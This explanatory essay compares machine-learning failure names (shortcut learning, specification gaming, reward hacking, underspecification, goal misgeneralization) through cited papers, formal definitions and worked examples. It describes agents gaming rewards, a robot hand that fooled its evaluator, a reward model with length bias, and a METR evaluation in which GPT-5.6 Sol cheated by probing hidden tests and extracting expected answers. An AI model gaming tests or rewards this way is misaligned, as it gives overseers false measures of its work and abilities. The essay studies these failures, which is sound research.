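# Parallel vocabularies for the same failures in mainstream machine learning and alignment research

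## What counts as one failure with two names?

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from examples or trial and error instead of rules a programmer wrote. Such a program can do well by the measure its designers chose and still fail to do what they wanted. Researchers have many names for this sort of failure, including shortcut learning, specification gaming, reward hacking, underspecification and goal misgeneralization. Some of these names come from general machine learning and others from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. The overlap between the names matters because a remedy for one failure may work for another, and because anyone who searches for an idea under only one name will miss what others wrote about it under a different one.

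### A cow and a boat

An image classifier assigns labels to pictures. If nearly all the cows in the pictures it learns from stand in fields, it can label them correctly by detecting grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes how such a classifier appears faultless but mislabels cows that are away from grass, such as on a beach.

The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), which uses it only as an illustration, based on the tags a commercial service gave to photographs of cows on pasture and on a beach. The paper's measurements use images of wild animals from twenty camera traps. These are fixed cameras that fire automatically, so the background at each site hardly changes between pictures. The classifier's error rate was 19.06 per cent at sites included in the training data and 41.04 per cent at new ones. This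 large gap does not show that the background was the cause, because the light and camera angle also differ at a new site.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent (a program that acts and learns from the results) that played the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers put the game into an internal benchmark on the assumption that the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human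 players.

The boat has since become a stock example, and its details have changed slightly in retelling. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the targets as reward shaping, meaning extra rewards that a designer adds along the way to make a task easier to learn. In OpenAI's account, the points were part of the original game.

One reason to call these the same failure is that in each, the designers wanted one thing, the training favoured something that usually went along with it, and the system ended up with the second thing. A reason to call them different is that the boat never stops scoring, whereas the classifier's answers on beach images are wrong even by the measure it was trained on. Comparing them further requires some vocabulary.

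### Data, objectives and intentions

Developers usually split their data at random into a training set, which the program learns from, and a held-out set (or test set), which they use to check the program on examples it was not trained on. Both sets come from the same source, so success on the held-out set shows only that the program has found a rule that works on similar data.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the limitation by training a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters moved the shapes elsewhere, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned to classify by position. Rules based on shape or on the number of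 white pixels would have scored just as well on the held-out pictures, since the moons were smaller than the stars. More held-out data of the same kind cannot distinguish the three rules; that takes a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data or situations in training and those the system meets later. The link between position and label, like the link between grass and cows, is a spurious correlation, meaning a statistical link between the answer and something irrelevant to the intended task.

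Training also needs a target. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe it as an objective function, a mathematical expression that measures how well a model is doing. Training gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve that measure. In a classifier, the measure is usually a loss, which rises with mistakes, so training lowers it. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, it is a reward, which training raises. This difference in direction doesn't matter here. The *specified objective* will mean whichever loss, reward or score a system is trained or judged on, and the *intended outcome* will mean what the designers wanted, whether or not the specified objective captures it.

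There is nearly always a gap between the two, because designers can seldom write down exactly what they want. Instead they write down a proxy, a simpler quantity that stands in for it, as points stood in for winning the boat race. Rudner and Toner extend the idea to image classification, where making the fewest mistakes on a given collection of labelled pictures is a proxy for labelling any picture correctly. In that vocabulary, the grass detector and the circling boat both exploit a proxy. Krakovna and colleagues similarly broaden "task specification" to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward. Under such a broad definition, a photograph collection in which every cow stands in a field is itself a faulty specification, which makes the two cases very similar. But once a specification includes the data, the environment and the reward, almost any unwanted behaviour that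 comes out of training counts as a specification problem, and the word no longer helps to decide what to fix.

### Two communities that share their conferences

"Mainstream machine learning" is a convenient label for research that appears at general machine learning, vision and language venues and does not have alignment as its stated aim. The best-known general conferences are NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, and the best-known language conferences are ACL and EMNLP. Alignment researchers also publish at these conferences, as well as on company blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where a post can prompt years of discussion without being peer reviewed.

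A conference's name is therefore a poor guide to which community a paper belongs to. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a survey of 69,290 papers from ten venues, calls the machine learning and language conferences "mainstream" because they host most peer-reviewed technical safety work. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, an alignment paper that opens with the spinning boat, appeared at NeurIPS in 2022. Researchers from the two communities also mix. Krakovna and her co-authors worked at DeepMind, a company known for its game-playing agents, and in their post they thank Hado van Hasselt and Csaba Szepesvari, both established reinforcement learning researchers, for feedback.

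The overlap between the two groups is harder to measure. The closest attempt is Roytburg and Miller (2025). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* maps co-authorship across twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and finds that 83.1 per cent of the links joined authors in the same camp. But the camps were AI safety and AI ethics, so the figure doesn't measure the divide between alignment and the rest of machine learning. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then filtered the matches down to 6,442. A paper that used a different name for the same failure, and matched no keyword on either list, would have dropped out at the first step. The corpus also excludes preprints and forum posts, and much of alignment's vocabulary began in forum posts.

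### Jangle and jingle

Educational psychologists call it the jangle fallacy to assume that two things differ because they have different names. Kelley (1927) named the fallacy in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, out of concern that schools were giving children separate tests of "intelligence" and "achievement" and reading meaning into the difference between the scores. He estimated that at least 90 per cent of what the two kinds of test measured was the same in nature. Teachers kept the two apart largely because the words sounded different.

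Kelley coined the term "jangle fallacy", but its counterpart, the "jingle fallacy", was already in circulation. The jingle fallacy is assuming that things are the same because they share a name. Kelley's example is "college student", a phrase that lumps together part-time and full-time students, residents and extension students, first-years and people about to graduate. He took the example from Thorndike's *An introduction to the theory of mental and social measurements* (1904), and he reports that Thorndike was quoting a Professor Aikins for the name "jingle".

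Psychologists still use the terms "jingle" and "jangle". *Overarching Principles for the Organization of Socioemotional Constructs* blames both fallacies for isolating measures of social and emotional skill from the rest of psychological research. Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020) quotes the psychologist J. Block, who complained in 1995 that the two errors waste scientific time. Block also suggested that jangle can arise when researchers who do not know the history of their subject reinvent a concept and give it a new label.

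Both errors are risks here. "Shortcut learning" and "specification gaming" might be a jangle, two names for the same failure. "Alignment" is at least sometimes a jingle, one name for two different problems. Roytburg and Miller describe safety researchers using the word for a problem of control and ethics researchers using it for a problem of justice.

Kelley's argument was more careful than the slogan later writers made of it. He granted that intelligence and achievement differ slightly, and he did not object to using two close words to draw a fine distinction. He objected to classifying a whole school grade by a difference that the tests could rarely detect. It is therefore useful to ask how much two terms share, and whether a given argument depends on what they do not share. Kelley could give both tests to the same children and compute how far the scores agreed. The names of machine learning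 failures have no such common scale, so they have to be compared through definitions and experiments.

### Four questions for every pair

A fixed set of questions keeps that comparison honest. The table applies them to the two opening cases.

| Question | Classifier that detects grass | Boat that circles |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system still score highly on the specified objective when it fails? | No. A wrong label on a beach picture counts as an error. | Yes, about 20 per cent above human players. |
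| Does the failure need a distribution shift? | Yes. It shows only where cows and grass come apart. | No. The agent circles in the same game it trained on. |
| Does the system remain competent? | Not at labelling animals. | Yes. It times its passes to the targets' return. |
| Does the term name a behaviour, a trained model or a training procedure? | "Shortcut" names a decision rule that a trained model carries out. | "Specification gaming" names a behaviour. |

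The answer to the first question depends on what "when it fails" means. The classifier already relies on grass when it scores well on held-out pictures of pasture. Someone who counts that reliance as the failure, and the beach picture only as the point where people notice it, would answer yes and would not need a shift either. Much of the disagreement over whether the two cases are the same comes from different choices about what to count as the failure.

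Competence is a separate question because it affects how dangerous a failure is and how easy it is to spot. A system that stops working in a new setting tends to get noticed. The boat agent, by contrast, did something difficult well. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such behaviour is a good sign for people who design learning algorithms rather than rewards, since it shows that the algorithm can find ways to achieve whatever objective it is given.

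The last question helps avoid confusing categories. A behaviour is something a system does on a particular occasion, whereas a trained model has its decision rule all the time, even when nothing goes wrong. Underspecification is a property of a training procedure that cannot distinguish between models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. Terms from different categories cannot be synonyms, even when one of the things they name causes the other.

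The questions can also sort a case that appears in both literatures. Geirhos and colleagues open with a list of failures, many of which they trace to shortcuts, and the list includes hiring software that favoured men. Rudner and Toner use software of this kind, an Amazon tool that gave applicants one to five stars, as an example of misspecification. Amazon's engineers had trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired before, and it marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Like the cow classifier, the tool learned from labelled examples. Yet it did well by its specified objective, resemblance to past hires, partly because it marked women down, and it did so without any change in the data. The answers to the first two questions are therefore the same for the tool as for the boat.

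### Sameness, connection and influence

The four questions can show that two terms mean the same thing, but not whether the people behind the terms had anything to do with one another. A good deal of confusion comes from mixing up these two issues.

Two terms name the same failure if they describe the same problem, and definitions and experiments are the evidence for that. The terms need no shared history, since two researchers who have never heard of each other can describe one failure in different words, which is convergent rediscovery. Geirhos and colleagues say that work on shortcuts had long gone on under other terms, such as dataset bias, learning under covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect. They are describing a shared problem, which does not establish that researchers who wrote about one of these had read the work on another.

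Bodies of work can be closely connected through common authors, citations or a shared source without being about the same thing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, set out five problems, and Roytburg and Miller's summary lists reward hacking and robustness to distributional shift separately. The boat falls under reward hacking, and the cow fits robustness to distributional shift. The same people wrote about both in the same document and treated them as separate problems.

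A claim of influence needs the most evidence, because the earlier work must have reached the later author and affected what that author wrote. Thorndike's influence on Kelley is easy to establish because Kelley cites the page. Most cases are harder. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues wrote that an agent can find a "shortcut" to a large reward, and in the same year Geirhos and colleagues used "shortcut" as their name for a kind of decision rule. "Shortcut" is an ordinary English word, so its appearance in both places is no evidence that either group took it from the other. Saying that one did, without further evidence, would risk a *false claim of influence*, which is saying that one line of work drew on another when it did not, or did so only in passing. The opposite error is a *false claim of independence*, which is saying that two lines of work are unconnected when one did draw on the other.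 This error is easy to make when the two use different names.

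## Is shortcut learning the same failure as specification gaming?

Shortcut learning and specification gaming are different failures in the cases that made the terms familiar. A classifier that relies on a shortcut scores worse when the data change, whereas an agent that games its specification keeps scoring well. The difference shrinks when a second trained model assigns the score, as often happens with language models, because the model being scored can exploit a shortcut that the scoring model has learned.

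### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues place shortcuts within four nested sets of decision rules. The largest set contains every possible rule, including answering "star" whenever a picture has a white pixel, which fails even in training because pictures of moons have white pixels too. The second set contains only rules that work on the training data. Some of these overfit, which means they fail on held-out pictures from the same source. The third set contains only rules that also work on the held-out pictures, and such rules can do very well on a benchmark. The smallest set is the intended solution, which also works on data that differ systematically from the training data. A shortcut is a rule that passes the held-out test but fails on the systematically different data.

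Their star-and-moon experiment used 4,000 training pictures, half of each shape, to compare a fully connected network with a convolutional one trained with the same loss. In the fully connected network, each unit in the first layer gives every pixel its own weight, so position is easy to use. This network got every training picture right, but only 51.0 per cent of 2,000 test pictures in which the shapes could appear anywhere. The convolutional network slid the same small filters over the whole picture and averaged their outputs, which discards most information about position. It got every picture right in both sets.

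The two networks had the same data and the same loss, so neither the data nor the loss can explain by itself why one network took the shortcut. But the experiment does not show that the convolutional network learned the intended rule. The test pictures varied the position of the shapes but not their size, so a network that counted white pixels could also have scored 100 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a test with random sizes would rule out pixel counting, but they did not include one in the toy experiment.

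### Relevance depends on the task

Geirhos and colleagues identify a shortcut by the test it fails. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) consider this insufficient, partly because it does not cover where shortcuts come from. They define a shortcut by the features a model relies on.

They treat a task as a mapping from input features to a target feature. In their running example, the target is whether a photographed bird is a landbird or a waterbird, and the input features include the bird's appearance and the background. $F_{\text{relevant}}$ is the subset of input features that are relevant to the task as its designers intend it, and $c(f_i, f_j)$ is the strength of the correlation, from 0 to 1, between an input feature $f_i$ and the target $f_j$. The correlation is spurious if $f_i$ is not in $F_{\text{relevant}}$. A shortcut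 appears when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

The size of $c$ doesn't affect whether a feature is spurious. A background that predicted the label perfectly would still be spurious, and Steinmann and colleagues fault an earlier definition, by Ye and colleagues, for not covering such cases. A classifier that looks for water to identify ducks has a shortcut even if it is never shown a duck on a lawn. Under this definition, the failure is the reliance itself, and wrong answers are a symptom of it.

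Spurious correlations can come from the world or from data collection. Waterbirds appear over water more often than landbirds do, so even a representative set of photographs would contain that correlation. But if only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, the correlation between signature and label comes from the collection, and better sampling would remove it.

The relevant features also change with the designers' purpose. If they wanted to sort the same labeled pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious, even if the pictures and labels stayed the same. Shortcut learning therefore depends on an intended outcome just as much as specification gaming does. Steinmann and colleagues begin their explanation of why models learn shortcuts by noting that most training tasks are loosely defined. The pictures and labels used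 to train a bird classifier, for example, don't specify that it should rely on the bird rather than the water. An alignment researcher could describe this as a misspecified task. Other causes they list have less to do with specification, such as a spurious feature being easier to learn than the relevant one, or the relevant feature being noisier.

### The letter of the objective

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Besides the circling boat, they describe a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. Picking the block up and placing it is fairly hard, so the arm turned it upside down, which put the bottom face on top.

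They attribute this kind of failure to the reward, not the learning algorithm. A strong algorithm can find an intricate solution that exploits a slight error in the reward, while a weak one might never discover it and so end up closer to what the designer wanted. The reverse happened with the stars and moons, where a network better suited to the task avoided the shortcut without any change to the objective.

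For a formal definition, the usual starting point is Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. The conference version of the paper has "Gaming" in its title where the preprint has "Hacking", so even this one piece of work goes by two names. It compares two reward functions, which can be thought of as the proxy $R_1$ and the true reward $R_2$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ are the total rewards that the policy can expect under each function. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

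$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, a change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but no set of clean rooms scores higher on the proxy than a set that is worth more to the owner. An incomplete proxy can therefore be safe in this sense, although a small change in the rooms' values to the owner can make a proxy unsafe. A proxy that gives 1 for every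 room is unhackable if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, but not if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen alone is worth more than the other two rooms together.

The definition is narrower than ordinary usage in one respect and much broader in another. Skalse and colleagues introduce reward hacking as what happens when optimising a proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward, but they define "hackable" as a relation between two reward functions. The relation is symmetric, so either function could be the proxy, and it holds even if no agent ever finds the bad policy.

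Nearly every pair of reward functions is also hackable. The expected reward of a policy is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of those frequencies, and unless two directions coincide, some change of policy raises one expected reward and lowers the other. If an agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, a pair is unhackable only if one reward is constant or both rank all policies identically. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.) The fact that a proxy is hackable is therefore very weak evidence that an agent will hack it, and Skalse and colleagues describe their definitions as conservative.

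Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, come closer to ordinary usage by adding a baseline. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as typical human driving, so that it is a reasonable thing to optimise in the first place. Reward hacking then means ending up with less true reward than the reference policy earns. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the condition as

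$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $\tilde r$ the proxy, $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ the best policy by the proxy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy. With human players as the reference, the circling boat qualifies, provided that points and progress round the course go together in human play.

The baseline also shows how specification gaming resembles shortcut learning. The proxy correlates with the true reward as long as the agent behaves roughly like the reference policy, just as grass correlates with cows in photographs taken on farms. Optimisation then moves the agent to behaviour for which the correlation no longer holds.

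### New data or a new measure

A constructed example makes the difference between the two failures easier to see. Suppose that 95 per cent of the cows in a collection of photographs stand on grass and 95 per cent of the camels stand on sand. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" gets 95 per cent of each animal right, so it scores 95 per cent whatever the ratio of cows to camels. In a second collection with the proportions reversed, only 5 per cent of the cows stand on grass and 5 per cent of the camels on sand. The same rule now scores 5 per cent, far worse than guessing, because the background usually points to the wrong animal. If the backgrounds were random, the rule would score about 50 per cent, roughly what the fully connected network scored when the stars and moons could appear anywhere.

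Now suppose that three successive versions of a boat-race agent score 400, 800 and 1,200 points in the same game, but none of them ever finishes a race. Running the game again won't reveal the problem, because the latest version will score about 1,200 again. A tester can keep the same data but must change the measure from points to finished races, whereas exposing the grass rule requires measuring accuracy on different data.

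Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) make almost the same distinction in a footnote to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They study agents that competently pursue the wrong goal after a distribution shift, such as one that runs to the end of a video-game level and ignores the coin it was trained to collect. They write that a model with a misspecified reward does something unintended and still scores highly, while in goal misgeneralization the model scores poorly on the reward it was trained with. The footnote does not mention shortcut learning, but elsewhere they compare goal misgeneralization with supervised models that use unreliable features, since both work on familiar data and fail on unfamiliar data. If failures are classified by whether the model still scores well, shortcut learning belongs with goal misgeneralization rather than specification gaming.

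Whether a failure needs a distribution shift is a less reliable test because, as Langosco and colleagues note, a misspecified proxy can also give good results in training and fail only in new situations. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every gram of dirt it picks up. In training it has no way to make more dirt, so it cleans well. Its new home has potted plants, and it tips out the soil to collect it. This failure needs a shift as much as the grass rule does, but it is still specification gaming because emptying the pots raises the robot's score.

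Competence is hard to judge in a classifier. The grass rule can be described as bad at finding cows or excellent at finding grass, and accuracy alone is not enough to choose between these descriptions. Calling the rule "incompetent" therefore means little more than that the designers wanted a different one. Langosco and colleagues observe that capability and goal are difficult to separate in supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works, and goal to understanding what the reward is for. The agent that drives its boat in circles is clearly good at handling the boat.

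Shortcut learning and specification gaming are not synonyms. A shortcut is a rule, and gaming is a behaviour that such a rule can lead to.

The formal definitions separate shortcut learning from specification gaming less clearly than the examples do. Suppose an environment shows four kinds of picture equally often: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. The true reward is 1 for each correct label. The proxy reward is 1.9 for a correct label on a picture with the usual background and 0.1 on one with the unusual background, which reproduces the 95-to-5 mixture of the training photographs. The grass rule then averages 0.95 per picture on the proxy and 0.5 on the true reward. A rule that recognises the animal correctly nine times in ten, whatever the background, averages 0.9 on both. Moving from the animal rule to the grass rule raises the proxy and lowers the true reward,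 so the pair is hackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues. The same classifier behaviour can therefore be described as the result of a shift in the data or of a difference between two rewards.

So the contrast depends on which score counts as the specified objective. If that objective is accuracy on held-out pictures from the original source, the term "specification gaming" fits the grass rule too.

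### Behaviours that fit both descriptions

Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" more loosely when they turn from classifiers to agents. They mention an algorithm that was meant to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game to avoid losing, and they describe reward functions whose unexpected shortcuts allow reward hacking. Here the shortcut is a loophole in the objective, not a rule inside a model. Pausing doesn't fit their definition of a shortcut either, because it prevents defeat in any version of Tetris with a pause button, however unfamiliar. The passage is good evidence that they considered shortcut learning and specification gaming related, but weaker evidence that the two are the same.

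Simulators provide a closer match. Krakovna and colleagues count exploiting simulator bugs as specification gaming, and describe a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of moving robots from simulation to the real world can be seen as narrow shortcut learning, in which the system adapts to details of the simulation. Both descriptions could apply to the sliding robot. It games the specification by scoring well in the simulator without walking. On a real floor the same movement would probably get it nowhere, and its score would fall, as one would expect of a shortcut.

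### When the score is itself a learned model

Many developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns to predict those choices and gives each answer a score. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The language model's specified objective is therefore the output of another model, which may itself have learned a shortcut.

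Models that process text pick up on superficial cues. Geirhos and colleagues report that the language model BERT exceeded chance on a test of reasoning about arguments partly by detecting the word "not", and that its performance dropped to chance once researchers removed such cues from the data. They also report that language systems depend on word length. The corresponding risk in a reward model is length bias, which means scoring longer answers higher regardless of their quality.

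The table gives a hypothetical example. Before this stage of training, the language model writes only the two shorter kinds of answer, brief and full, in equal numbers, so people compare only those. They always prefer the full answer because it contains more of what they need. The reward model learns to give one point per hundred words.

| Answer | Length in words | Score from the reward model | Quality out of 10, to a careful reader |
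|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and correct | 100 | 1 | 6 |
| Full and correct | 200 | 2 | 9 |
| Full, then padded | 400 | 4 | 5 |
| The same points over and over | 800 | 8 | 2 |

The reward model is right on every held-out comparison, because these also consist of brief and full answers. It has still learned a shortcut, because length is not what makes an answer good. The language model then learns to write longer answers. Its score and the quality of its answers improve together up to about 200 words. Beyond that, the score keeps rising while the quality falls, and by the end of training the model writes 800 words of repetition.

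Each definition now applies, but not all to the same model. The reward model has a shortcut by the definition of Steinmann and colleagues. Switching from the full answer to the repetitive one raises the score from 2 to 8 and lowers the quality from 9 to 2, so the pair of rewards is hackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues. Average quality fell from 7.5 to 2 during this stage, so the language model is also reward hacking by the standard of Laidlaw and colleagues. If people compared the padded answers with the full ones, the reward model would predict their choices badly, even though the language model still has an excellent score. There is also a distribution shift, because training led the language model to produce unfamiliar answers, while the users and their questions stayed the same.

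Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a reward model learned from human feedback can be misspecified for reasons such as poor generalisation. They did not mention shortcuts, but a shortcut shows up as poor generalisation, so their sentence describes shortcut learning in the reward model as a cause of specification gaming by the agent.

Experiments with learned rewards show a similar pattern. Skalse and colleagues cite Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who found many examples of agents exploiting learned reward models in Atari games, and point to plots in which the proxy and the true reward rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses. They also cite Pan and colleagues (2022), who constructed proxy rewards by hand for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. A reward written by hand cannot have learned a shortcut, so gaming can evidently occur without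 one.

A learned reward can also go wrong without a shortcut. In an experiment by Christiano and colleagues (2017), a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping it. Krakovna and colleagues say that the hand fooled the human evaluator, while Skalse and colleagues say that it tricked the reward model. These would be different failures. If the people who watched the video approved of the hovering, a reward model that scored it highly had learned their judgements correctly, and the judgements were wrong. The model failed to generalise only if it gave a high score to something they would have rejected.

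The two vocabularies suggest different interventions. Someone who thinks of length bias as a shortcut will try to correct the reward model, for instance by adding comparisons in which the longer answer is worse. Geirhos and colleagues report that changing the training data to block a particular shortcut has worked for image classifiers that relied too much on texture. Someone who thinks of length bias as gaming may instead limit how far training can move the language model from its earlier behaviour. In the table, a limit of 200 words would produce the best answer even though the reward model's shortcut would remain. But choosing the right limit requires knowing where quality starts to fall, which the reward model was supposed to measure.

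*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* corrects the reward function and proves that, under certain conditions, the best policy according to the repaired function earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. The repaired function is therefore not hackable in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues. It could still rely on irrelevant features, however, as long as this shortcut never pushed the policy's true reward below the reference policy's.

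### A time horizon that depends on the treatment of cheating

Gaming can also distort tests of what a model can do. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested the model on software tasks to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

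METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Both are specification gaming if the specification is the automatic score. If the specification also includes the written instructions, a model that uses a forbidden strategy violates the literal specification, and "disobedience" would be the better word.

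METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none stated |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest, although the model and its attempts at the tasks are the same. Only the measure changed, as with the boat that never finishes. Discarding the attempts is not a neutral choice, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. The set contains few such tasks to begin with; The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the 228 are meant to take 16 hours or more.

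METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also notes that the rate of cheating can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, not only on the model. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

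## Is underspecification the same failure as goal misgeneralization?

Goal misgeneralization often starts from underspecification, but neither term implies the other. Underspecification is a property of a training procedure, whereas goal misgeneralization is something a single trained model does despite a correct training objective. Many underspecified procedures produce models that can't usefully be said to have goals, and an agent can keep pursuing a wrong goal even when its training data contain some evidence against that goal.

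### Equal scores, different models

The simplest example in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) is a common model of infectious disease with two unknown numbers: $\beta$, the rate at which infected people pass the disease on, and $D$, the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine that difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ individually.

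Suppose the growth rate is 0.2 a day. A disease with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ fits, and so does one with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. Infections peak at about 30 per cent of the population in the first case and about 5 per cent in the second. The pair a curve-fitting program returns depends on the value of $D$ where it starts its search, and checking that pair against more early data will not reveal whether it is wrong.

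D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, argue that much of modern machine learning is in the same position. Let $R_P(f)$ be the expected loss of a model $f$ on data from the training distribution $P$, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be the models available to the training procedure. The near-optimal models are then

$$\mathcal{F}^*_\varepsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

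D'Amour and colleagues describe this set in words and leave open how near is near enough. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ makes that choice explicit, and a good deal turns on it below. They then apply a stress test, which measures something that ordinary held-out data do not, such as accuracy on blurred pictures. If $S(f)$ is a model's score on the stress test, the spread over the near-optimal set is

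$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}^*_\varepsilon} S(f) - \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}^*_\varepsilon} S(f).$$

A large spread means that the procedure has left open something that matters in use.

Nobody can list every near-optimal neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network many times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. The resulting networks are a small sample of the near-optimal set, so the differences between them probably understate how much networks vary across the whole set.

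One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, each trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. It also used BiT, a larger network that had already learned from a much bigger collection and was adapted to ImageNet 30 separate times. The stress tests used deliberately damaged ImageNet pictures and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

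| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

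The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. Changing the brightness had little effect on the variation, so a training procedure can be badly underspecified for one purpose and hardly at all for another. A copy's score on ordinary pictures was a poor guide to its score on damaged ones, so developers could not have found the robust copies by picking the best performers on held-out data.

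In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models agreed with human judgements about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The stress test compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man or a woman. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a second task, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 0.960 and 0.965 while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

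D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which a model that follows the intended rule cannot match the best held-out score. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information from the doctor's examination, so a classifier that ignored them would have done worse on held-out pictures. Retraining the classifier with another seed should reproduce the fault. In an underspecified failure, a better model can score equally well, but training may or may not produce it.

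The same pattern has turned up in newer systems. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six seeds of a language model adapted to recognise speech. Its word error rate varied between seeds by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings, but by 8.57 on Common Voice, a different set of recordings. A version with a decoder four times the size showed ranges of 0.06 and 2.66, though this comparison used only three seeds, which may partly explain the smaller gap. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that in medical imaging, if two copies of one model can differ significantly, a significant difference between two models is weaker evidence that one is better.

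*PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty pre-training runs of language models and finds that accuracy on four standard tasks was generally consistent across seeds at each model size. The only two outliers were runs in which the loss spiked during training. Models from an underspecified training pipeline also score equally on standard tasks, so this consistency does not show that the models would agree under a stress test.

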